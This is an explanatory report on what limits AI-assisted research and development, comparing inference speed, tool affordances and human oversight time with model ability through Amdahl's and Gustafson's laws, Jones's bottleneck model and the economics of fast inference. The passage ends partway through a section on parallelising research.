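# What limits AI-assisted research and development: inference speed, tools and human oversight

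## The claim that something other than model ability limits AI-assisted research

In AI-assisted research and development, people hand part of the work to artificial intelligence systems, today mostly large language models. These models write and debug code, run experiments, read papers and draft reports. Much of the discussion concerns AI research itself, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". The report came out of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive entirely.

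Many people who use or forecast AI systems argue that the pace of AI-assisted research now depends less on model ability than on how fast the models run, what their tools let them do, and how much human time it takes to direct and check them. Others reply that the main limit is still model ability, or that it is experiments. If the first group is right, a laboratory may gain more from faster chips, better software or extra reviewers than from a more capable model, and forecasts based only on model ability will overestimate the pace of research.

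### One task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that its training text contains too many near-identical documents. She wants to know whether deleting the duplicates would let a small language model reach the same test score with less training. She asks an agent to build the filtered dataset, train one model on the original data and another on the filtered data, and compare the two.

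The word "agent" has had many meanings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a definition that Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic gave at a developer conference that May: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Willison now assumes this meaning when a programmer mentions building an agent, though he warns that people outside the trade may be thinking of a travel agent or a replacement for an employee. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. The model's own output determines an agent's next step, so agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

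*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the researcher's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the name of the current folder, and rules about when the agent must ask permission before running a command. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. It then produces new tokens incrementally, and software turns them back into text. Running a trained model in this way to get output is called inference.

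Each round of inference produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which asks the harness to carry out an action such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back for another round. In the example, the first call might open the existing training script. Another might write a filter for duplicates, and a third might try the filter on a small sample, where it crashes. The prompt for the next round then includes the error message. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

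Because every round begins with the whole history, the computation would grow with the square of the conversation's length if the server redid all of it each time. Codex avoids most of this growth by keeping the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, so the server can reuse its work from the previous round. Each model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one inference call can use. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

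Two training runs then occupy a cluster of chips for, say, six hours, while the agent has little to do except look at the logs. When the runs end, the agent reads the scores, draws a chart, writes its final message and returns control to the researcher.

She now has to check the result, including whether both models saw the same amount of text, whether the filter removed documents that only looked like duplicates, and whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce. If something is wrong, she writes back and a new turn begins. She may also have had to step in earlier, because agents can pause at a checkpoint or an obstacle to wait for a person's judgement.

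So the hours on this small project went to inference, tools, training runs, checking, and the researcher's thinking and writing.

### A map of AI research work

A single task shows only part of what an AI company's research staff do. They also decide how many chips a project can have and keep those chips working. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, is a first attempt at a fuller description of this work. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States by their tasks and skills. Economists use it to study automation, but its entry for computer and information research scientists is too broad to describe AI research and development in detail. The first task listed, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

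Epoch AI's version has six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it to sort the work that the company's researchers give to agents, and describes each category in a few words. The table shows these descriptions next to the example.

| Phase | What it covers, after OpenAI | In the duplicate-text project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Picking this question over others and giving it chips |
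| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Settling what the two runs must have in common |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the filter and producing the filtered text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Training both models, restarting one that crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Comparing scores and looking for errors |
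| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Telling colleagues whether to adopt the filter |

Each phase has an input and an output. The "run" phase, for instance, might start with a benchmark (a standard test for models) and its supporting software, and end with a set of final results. Epoch AI divides that phase into monitoring runs in progress, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. Its researchers split any task that contained parts AI would plausibly take over at very different times.

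They also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the work with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. A task rated 4 still takes some of a person's time, so the ratings alone don't show where the waiting happens.

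Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also notes a more basic problem, that the list describes how people do AI research now. AI systems that pass results to each other directly may not need a memo summarising findings, and future systems might make progress in ways unlike anything on the list. Toner and colleagues cite an earlier interview-style study that divides the work differently, into six categories that include reading other people's work. They also point out that an organisation has to raise money, hire staff and buy or rent hardware. The six phases are still adequate for locating delays inside a research group.

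### What "binding" means

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It considers what would follow if AI became more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, with millions of copies running at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it equally wrong to expect such a system to transform the world within days and to expect it to add very little. He borrowed an idea from economists, who ask how much extra output one more unit of labour or capital would bring. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so more pilots do not help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in a given task, and which other inputs limit progress when intelligence is plentiful.

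In this report, the binding constraint, or bottleneck, on a piece of research is the input or step that would speed up the whole most if it were eased. Suppose a group's agents finish thirty pieces of work a week, but its staff can check only ten. Doubling the agents' speed would still leave ten checked pieces a week, while doubling the number of checkers would raise that to twenty. Checking is therefore the binding constraint for now. This reasoning is closely related to Amdahl's law in computer science.

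The definition depends on what would happen if a step got easier, which a timesheet alone cannot show. In the duplicate-text project, the training runs took six hours, perhaps longer than everything else together. If they ran overnight, or while the researcher worked on another project, cutting them to three hours might save her almost no time. A ten-minute wait for permission to run a command can delay the project more than the training runs do, if the request arrives just after she has gone home.

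Whether a step limits research also depends on how pace is measured. Someone who needs one answer urgently cares about the time from request to result. A laboratory with hundreds of projects under way may care more about how many sound results it gets per month, and it can tolerate slow individual tasks if it can run many at once.

### The three forms of the claim

The first form of the claim is that inference limits research, so faster or more plentiful inference would raise its pace even if models became no more able. A model that can do a task still has to produce the tokens, and each round of an agent loop has to wait for the one before. Serial speed, the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces, determines how long the researcher waits for her filter. Throughput, the number that a whole system produces for all its users, determines how many researchers can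 have agents working at the same time.

The second form of the claim is that tools limit the research. An agent can do only what its harness, permissions and interfaces allow, and some actions are much more awkward than others. Engineers call the actions available to an agent, and the ease of each, its tool affordances. If the agent in the example cannot start a training job itself, the project stops until a person does it, however good the model is. Slow software also delays the work, since a model that writes code in seconds may then wait many minutes for the tests to finish.

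The third form of the claim is that human time is the limit. People spend some of that time directing the work, which includes choosing the question, writing the request, and intervening when the agent goes off course. They spend the rest checking whether results are correct and fit for use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if people cannot review code as quickly as the company's model Claude can write it, their review will become the bottleneck to AI development.

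Ability can still matter when research is limited by speed, tools or human attention, and these limits are hard to separate from it. A more able model may need fewer attempts, and so fewer tokens, and people may need less time to catch its mistakes. The careful version of the claim is that, with current models, a realistic improvement in speed, tools or human attention would speed up research more than a realistic improvement in ability would.

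People can also disagree about what a failure shows. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software around the model and predict that performance will jump once that software improves. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the tools while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse.

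### How the answer varies by field and over time

Amodei's own list of limits was broader than these three, because he had all of science and society in view. Intelligence, he suggested, runs up against:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theories are many and accelerator results few;
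- intrinsic complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments;
- the laws of physics.

He left out inference speed because he imagined a system that was already fast and ran in millions of copies. He did include tools, counting existing software among the slow parts of the outside world, and he included the time it takes to communicate with people. The present claim applies his question about a future system to the systems that laboratories have now.

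What limits AI-assisted research should differ from one field to another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) starts from Amodei's question and treats research as a collection of tasks. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Jones compares two projects. In the first, which uses administrative data from the US government, the researcher proposes the study, obtains approval from the Census Bureau, gets access to a secure data centre, learns how the databases work, writes the analysis code, and completes a disclosure process before the results can leave. The second is a search for a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation and the structure of a protein, then look for a compound that works without serious side effects, testing in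 cells, then animals, then people. An agent that writes flawless statistical code would shorten the analysis in the first project but not the approvals. In the second, much of the time is taken up by biological tests.

The limiting factor also changes over time within a single field. OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other limits ease. Anthropic describes a similar shift. Once AI writes the code, attention moves to reviewing it, and once AI can run the experiments, someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. Because models and tools change every few months, an accurate account of what limits a laboratory's work may be out of date within half a year.

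Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles on his list over longer periods, for example by developing a laboratory method to replace slow animal experiments. He made an exception for physical laws, which he considered absolute.

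## How one slow step limits the whole

The arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s engineers disagreed about whether a machine with many processors could be much faster than one with a single processor. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, took the sceptical side. Among the obstacles he listed was data management, which affects every processor when a physical simulation sweeps through its grid along one axis and then another. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any job in which some steps get faster and others don't.

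### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share f of that time goes to steps that stay as slow as before, and the remaining share, 1 − f, goes to steps that become s times faster. The slow steps still take f, while the others now take (1 − f)/s. The speed-up S of the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the term (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/f. It cannot go higher, however large s becomes.

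Suppose the duplicate-text project takes twenty hours: ten to write the code, then six for the training runs, then four to check the result. Coding is half the total, so f is 0.5. If an agent writes the code ten times faster, coding takes one hour and the project takes eleven, so S is 20/11, or about 1.82. If the agent were a hundred times faster, the project would take 10.1 hours and S would be 1.98. Even if coding took no time, the project would take ten hours, only one hour less than with the first agent, and S would be 2. But if the agent stays at ten times faster and the laboratory halves the length of the training runs, the project takes eight hours and S is 2.5.

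The law is popular with people who doubt that AI will transform science soon. Blekhman applies it to biomedical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is illustrative, but Blekhman's list of slow steps makes a low figure plausible. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months.

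The value of f depends on when timing starts. AI can speed up only a small part of a biologist's project if timing starts at the grant application, but most of it if timing starts when the data arrive. Jeff Dean of Google has applied the same law to the software tools that agents use.

### Research as an average of many tasks

Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed. A research group can also decide how much of each task to do and how much to spend on it, and Jones builds these decisions into a model. Each research task in it has an output, r, which depends on how much labour or machinery the group puts in and how productive that input is. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some of them. "Machines" here includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The pace of progress is proportional to a generalised mean of the task outputs:

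pace ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), determines how far high output on one task can make up for low output on another. Different values of θ correspond to familiar kinds of average.

At θ = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, so strength in one task makes up for weakness in another, just as a student can lose points on one exam question and win them back on the next. At θ = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. Increasing any one output can then raise the result without limit, but if any output is zero, the result is zero.

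At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals. Small numbers affect it most because their reciprocals are large. As θ falls further, the result approaches the smallest number in the list. The table shows the result when one of two equally important tasks improves and the other stays at 1.

| Kind of average | θ | Outputs 1 and 1 | Outputs 1 and 100 | Outputs 1 and infinity |
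|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | no limit |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Smallest value | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) used the harmonic case to explain why he expects AI to accelerate research only moderately in many fields. If researchers became infinitely productive at half of the tasks in a search for a cancer treatment, their average productivity would only double. He also pointed out that 98 per cent is a very good score for an AI system on a mathematics test, but a rocket with 2 per cent of its systems failing doesn't fly.

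Economists describe these differences in terms of substitutes and complements. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can replace the other, and complements when each is more useful alongside the other. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which in this model equals 1/(1 − θ). It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. The lower the elasticity, the more a shortage of one input limits what the others can contribute.

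Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1. In the twenty-hour project, half of the original work runs at speed 1 and half at speed 10. The harmonic mean of 1 and 10 is 2/(1 + 0.1), or 1.82, the same speed-up as before. The mean is harmonic because the times of successive steps add up, and time is the reciprocal of speed. When the shares are unequal, the weights are f and 1 − f.

### The ceilings in Jones's model

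In Jones's model, the research group divides a fixed budget between people and machines to progress as fast as possible. Labour is around two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so he takes the machine share to be one third. A 1 per cent improvement in the machines then raises the pace of progress by about a third of 1 per cent, and this effect weakens as the machines get better. With θ = −1, machines a hundred times as productive roughly double the pace, and infinitely productive machines multiply it by 2.25.

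Amdahl's law with f at two thirds would give a gain of only 1.5. The gain is larger here because once machine tasks cost nothing, the group can spend the freed third of its budget on people. That buys 1.5 times as much human work, which raises the total gain to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Jones assumes that the group can hire at the going wage. If the remaining tasks need experts who are hard to find, the gain will be less than 2.25.

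Even that figure is probably too high for AI, since much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. Jones therefore also considers a case where AI does only half of the machine tasks. Infinitely good AI then raises the pace by a factor of 1.44.

The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the share of today's human tasks that people keep. With infinitely good machines and θ = −1, the pace rises to 2.25/ρ² times its present level. This limit is 4 times the present pace if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times if it takes over 90 per cent. The share is squared because each handover leaves fewer slow tasks and also lets the group concentrate its staff budget on those that remain.

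However, the ceiling can be far above the gains a laboratory would see. The next table applies Jones's formula to machines that improve by different amounts, using his assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
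| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

If people handed over 90 per cent of their tasks and machines were ten times as productive, research would go 14 times as fast, which would still be an enormous change but far less than 225 times.

Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his test for "transformative" AI. On these assumptions, AI cannot meet that test until it takes over a little more than half of the human tasks. Below that level, even Amodei's millions of brilliant copies would not be enough. The machines must also be clearly better value than people. If they were only just worth using, handing them every remaining task would leave the pace unchanged.

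The model is most useful when applied to one field at a time. In pure mathematics or software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, very capable AI could in principle speed up progress many times over. In drug development or particle physics, experiments take up a large share of the work, so the maximum speedup is lower. These estimates cover only the initial increase in pace. Later progress depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make, and on the feedback from AI research to better AI, which other models are designed to capture.

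### The evidence on θ

The results are very sensitive to θ, so it matters how accurately θ can be estimated. If AI replaces humans in 90 per cent of their tasks and machines are infinitely good, the ceiling is 3,375 at θ = −1/2, 225 at θ = −1 and 58 at θ = −2.

Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They used a production function like the one above and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with inputs. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. The agreement on sign across so many fields is striking, but some fields could have much weaker or stronger bottlenecks than the median, and the estimate for a typical field may not describe AI research.

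As an informal test, he also suggests checking whether progress took off when an important task became vastly easier. An economist would need a lifetime to invert a large matrix for a regression by hand. A computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up to match. AlphaFold, an AI system, made the hard task of predicting protein shapes fast and cheap, but developing a drug still involves many other steps. In his talk, Jones added that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled.

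These examples are good evidence against the arithmetic mean but weaker evidence for the harmonic mean, since a task can also have little effect because it is a small part of the whole. If the economy worked as a geometric mean in which computing had a weight of 3 per cent, a 10^17-fold improvement in computing would multiply output by about 3.2, close to the actual figure, with no fixed ceiling on output. The example from economics is weaker still because, as Jones acknowledged, nobody has a clear measure of how fast understanding in economics grows.

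### Doing more of what has become cheap

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), the classic reply to Amdahl, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Three simulations, of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, had serial shares of between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such shares, but the Sandia team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

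They got there by making the problems bigger. Gustafson pointed out that people with a more powerful computer rarely run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and fill roughly the same running time. Loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as they did before, so they become a tiny share of a much larger job. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the speed-up compared with running that larger job on one processor is

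scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

This is Gustafson's law, although Gustafson credited the idea to his colleague Edwin Barsis. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) stresses the law's main assumption, that the serial part does not grow with the problem, or grows too slowly to matter.

A researcher with a fast coding agent has the same option. She could keep her twenty-hour schedule, including ten hours of coding, and have the agent do coding work that would once have taken a hundred hours. With the ten hours of training and checking, she would finish work that used to take 110 hours in twenty, a gain of 5.5 times. This is the arithmetic mean of the speedups for coding (10) and for the other work (1). Gustafson's law uses an arithmetic average and Amdahl's law a harmonic one, so they rest on different assumptions about how much the additional work is worth.

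If she uses the agent to build a more thorough filter and the same two training runs can test it, the extra coding may be worth a lot, or nothing if the filter was already adequate. If she produces ten separate filters, each needs its own training runs and its own check, so the slow steps grow along with the coding. She then finishes only 1.82 times as many filters in a given period as before. Gustafson's reply is therefore weaker for research that depends on human review than for the simulations at Sandia. A computer's start-up routine doesn't get longer when the grid gets finer, but a person usually has more to check when given ten results than one.

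The two formulas are also easy to misapply because Amdahl's law uses the serial share of running time before the speed-up, while Gustafson's uses the share after it. In an example from *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, a job on ten processors spends 60 per cent of its running time on serial steps. Putting 60 per cent into Gustafson's law gives a speed-up of 4.6, but putting it into Amdahl's gives 1.6. On a single processor, the parallel part would have taken ten times as long, so the serial steps would have made up only 13 per cent of the total. With that share, Amdahl's law also gives 4.6.

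Surveys of researchers' time can go wrong in the same way. If agents have already taken over much of a team's coding, applying Amdahl's law to how the team spends its week now, without adjustment, will underestimate how much AI has already sped up the team's work.

### When the slow steps change too

Amdahl's law treats f as constant, but people reorganise their work when a delay matters enough. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform uses AI to design drugs. To save time elsewhere, the company built its own facility for animal experiments, obtained approval for its protocols in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby.

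Blekhman sees this as support for the bottleneck argument, since the speed came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That seems right about where the time was saved, but the case also suggests that the old timetable isn't a permanent limit, because fast drug design gave the company a reason to speed up the other steps. This is one company's announcement, and a first reading within 24 hours is still a very early step towards a medicine.

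Improving one step can also reduce how much of another step the project needs. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages together. A tenfold improvement at any one stage alone therefore raises research productivity tenfold. An equally weighted harmonic average of the four would rise by only about 29 per cent.

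Both formulas can be reasonable, depending on what improves, because the times of successive steps add up but their chances of success multiply. Suppose one design in ten survives testing. Using AI to produce designs twice as fast doesn't shorten testing, but if AI improves the designs so that one in five survives, the group needs half as many tests for each success. This gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%. AI can still shorten an experimental programme this way without running any of the experiments, and counting only the hours spent on each step would leave out this saving.

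### From human teams to AI

It is also uncertain whether Jones's estimate of θ applies to AI. His study with Ahmadpoor varied the people in research teams, not the abilities of machines. Jones acknowledges the difference and argues that the same analytic principles apply. The general logic seems to apply, since a missing step stops a project whether a person or a machine was supposed to do it, but the value of θ might be different for AI. A weak member of a human team may hold colleagues back through slow communication or poor judgement. An AI system could avoid some of these problems but make errors that are harder for people to spot.

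Using a single θ also assumes that every pair of tasks is equally substitutable. A laboratory may easily replace some experiments with simulations but have no substitute for a final safety test. Economists have separately estimated how well additional research labour can substitute for computing power, which matters a great deal for AI companies.

Jones proposes measuring θ for AI directly. PaperBench, which tests how well AI systems replicate twenty machine-learning papers, already divides that work into 8,316 parts that graders can mark separately. An experimenter could vary how well people or AI do individual parts and see how much the finished replications improve.

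## Inference speed and the supply of inference

Serial speed and throughput are separate limits on inference. A third is the total amount that a research group can afford, or that providers can sell it.

Limits on inference speed and limits on supply need different remedies. A second, identical cluster lets twice as many agents run, but each agent takes just as long to finish its task. A chip that produces tokens faster doesn't help a group that has spent its budget.

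### Why one copy is slow

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To produce a token, the chip fetches the weights from memory and combines them with the text so far, layer by layer. The next token depends on the one before it, so the chip then has to fetch the weights again. Reading a prompt is much quicker per token, because all of the prompt's tokens are known in advance and the chip can process many of them together.

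Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an interview with Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean, the discussion covers models with trillions of weights of which 1 to 5 per cent are active at a time. Take a model with two trillion weights, 2.5 per cent of them active, at one byte each. Every token requires the chip to read 50 gigabytes. If its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the most it can produce is

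8,000 GB per second ÷ 50 GB per token = 160 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic would not raise this figure, because the chip already spends most of its time waiting for data. Moving data also takes about a thousand times as much energy as a multiplication, according to the notes to Dean's interview.

Engineers can raise the ceiling by splitting the model across chips. Eight chips that each read an eighth of the active weights could in theory reach 1,280 tokens a second. But the chips have to exchange partial results at every layer, and these exchanges take up a growing share of the time as each chip has fewer weights to read. Fast connections between chips therefore matter a great deal, and Dean lists them among the strengths of Google's hardware.

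A smaller model is also faster, because there are fewer weights to read. Google uses distillation to train its smaller Flash models, which learn partly from the outputs of larger ones. Dean says that for several generations the new Flash model has been at least as good as the previous generation's larger Pro model. A laboratory that accepts the previous generation's level of ability can therefore often use a faster model.

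### Sharing a chip among many users

Serving one user at a time would waste most of the chip's computing capacity. Once the chip has fetched a set of weights, it can apply them to many conversations before fetching the next set. This is called batching, and it is the main reason inference is affordable.

Batching slows each user down, however, because at each step the server must also read a store of intermediate results for the text so far in every conversation. If each store takes up 1 gigabyte, a step with B conversations in the batch reads 50 + B gigabytes. Each user then gets 8,000/(50 + B) tokens a second, and the whole system produces B times that.

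| Conversations in the batch | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,333 |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 150 | 40 | 6,000 |

Cutting the batch from 150 conversations to 50 doubles the speed for each user but reduces total output by a third, so each token takes 1.5 times as much chip time. Cutting it from 150 to 10 makes each user's output 3.3 times as fast but takes 4.5 times as much chip time per token. Real systems don't follow these figures exactly. In a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, different conversations need different parts, so a bigger batch requires reading more weights. The chip's arithmetic speed also limits very large batches.

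The trade-off between throughput and serial speed makes it hard to tell why inference is slow. A provider that is short of chips can put more users in each batch instead of turning customers away, so a researcher may get low serial speed because the provider lacks throughput.

### Getting more tokens from each reading

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time the chip reads its weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes hardly longer than producing a single token, because the chip still reads the large model's weights only once and has spare computing capacity. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own.

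Suppose the small model drafts k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α (alpha), independently of the others. The large model's own token is certain. At least one drafted token survives with probability α, at least two with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes a twentieth as long as a pass, four drafts add a fifth to the time, and generation is 2.8 times as fast overall. At an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, it is only 1.6 times as fast. Even an endless draft would yield an average of no more than five tokens per pass at 80 per cent acceptance. A suitable rule for accepting and replacing tokens preserves the large model's probabilities,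 so the text need not get worse. But the method helps less in large batches, where the chip has less spare computing capacity.

The chip company Cerebras addresses the memory limit with processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. They keep the model's weights in memory on the wafer itself, which is much faster to read than memory on separate chips. This memory holds much less, however, so a large model must be split across several wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

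### What speed costs in late 2026

Those two figures imply a standard speed of around 54 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a similar speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) claims that the Ultrafast service is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Er writes for Cerebras, but takes the rivals' speeds from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

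Some smaller models also run at such speeds. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model at 939 tokens a second, followed by HyperNova 60B at 436. Neither was near the top of the firm's ranking for intelligence. Ultrafast was unusual because it offered one of the most capable models of the time at such speeds.

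OpenAI and Anthropic also sell more modest fast modes. Anthropic's *Fast mode* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard output speed from the same model, with no change in intelligence, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises the same speedup. The prices below are in dollars per million output tokens, as of November 2026. They come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and coding agent manual.

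| Service | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background work, within 8 hours | 24 | 6 | – |
| Standard | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Fast | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Ultrafast, to the end of February 2027 | 120 | 30 | – |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 240 | 60 | – |

The premium for moderate speed has fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate for a 2.5-fold speedup. Anthropic now charges twice the standard rate for the same speedup. The change could reflect cheaper methods, more chips or competition with OpenAI.

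The current premium for faster inference is small compared with a researcher's salary. Generating a million tokens takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second and 2.2 hours at 125. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster speed costs $40 more, or about $12 for each hour saved, excluding input costs. If the researcher has nothing else to do while she waits, the faster service is worth buying.

### When faster tokens shorten a project

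Serial speed matters most when each step depends on the last. A chain of one million dependent tokens takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens a second and 17 minutes at 1,000. An agent working on a mathematical proof could gain nearly the full tenfold speedup if software checks each step almost instantly.

The duplicate-text project would gain far less. With a fast coding agent it took eleven hours: one for coding, six for the training runs and four for checking. Suppose the agent spends 40 minutes of its hour on inference and the rest waiting for its tools. Making inference ten times faster would save 36 minutes, about 5 per cent of the project's time. The saving would be larger if agents also did most of the checking, because inference would then make up more of the total.

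Dean expects demand for speed to grow as tasks get larger. People who once asked a model for a few lines of code will ask for a whole software package, which requires the model to generate many more tokens. The interview's notes mention a future need for 10,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the million-token chain would take 100 seconds.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about research in its Ultrafast announcement. Its researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and the company expects the new service to allow several rounds in one working day. That gain is plausible for experiments that consist mostly of inference, such as testing a model on a long list of questions, but faster token generation would not shorten a six-hour training run. The announcement also advertises a product and contains no measurements of research output before and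 after the service was adopted.

Anthropic gave customers more cautious advice, recommending its first fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and the standard mode for long autonomous runs. Fast mode could save the most time on long runs, but if a run goes on overnight, finishing earlier may not help the researcher.

### Whether more copies can replace faster ones

Ten agents that each generate 100 tokens a second produce as many tokens in total as one agent that generates 1,000. The slow agents are just as good for ten unrelated projects, and probably cheaper, since they can share a batch. But nine of them can't help with a million-token chain in which each step depends on the one before, so the chain takes ten times as long as it would with the fast agent.

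One common way to use extra copies of a model is to have each attempt the whole task and keep the best result. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure will usually be lower. A person or a test also has to identify the successful attempt.

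Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a more general argument about the limits of adding copies in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He begins with the difference between making goods and finding ideas. A factory can make twice as many goods by doubling all its inputs and doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one team would, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results.

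Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such aids parallelisation technology, and includes in the term the software that Anthropic developed to coordinate teams of agents. At any moment, the effective amount of research is then

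effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that present methods can divide, coordinate and integrate)

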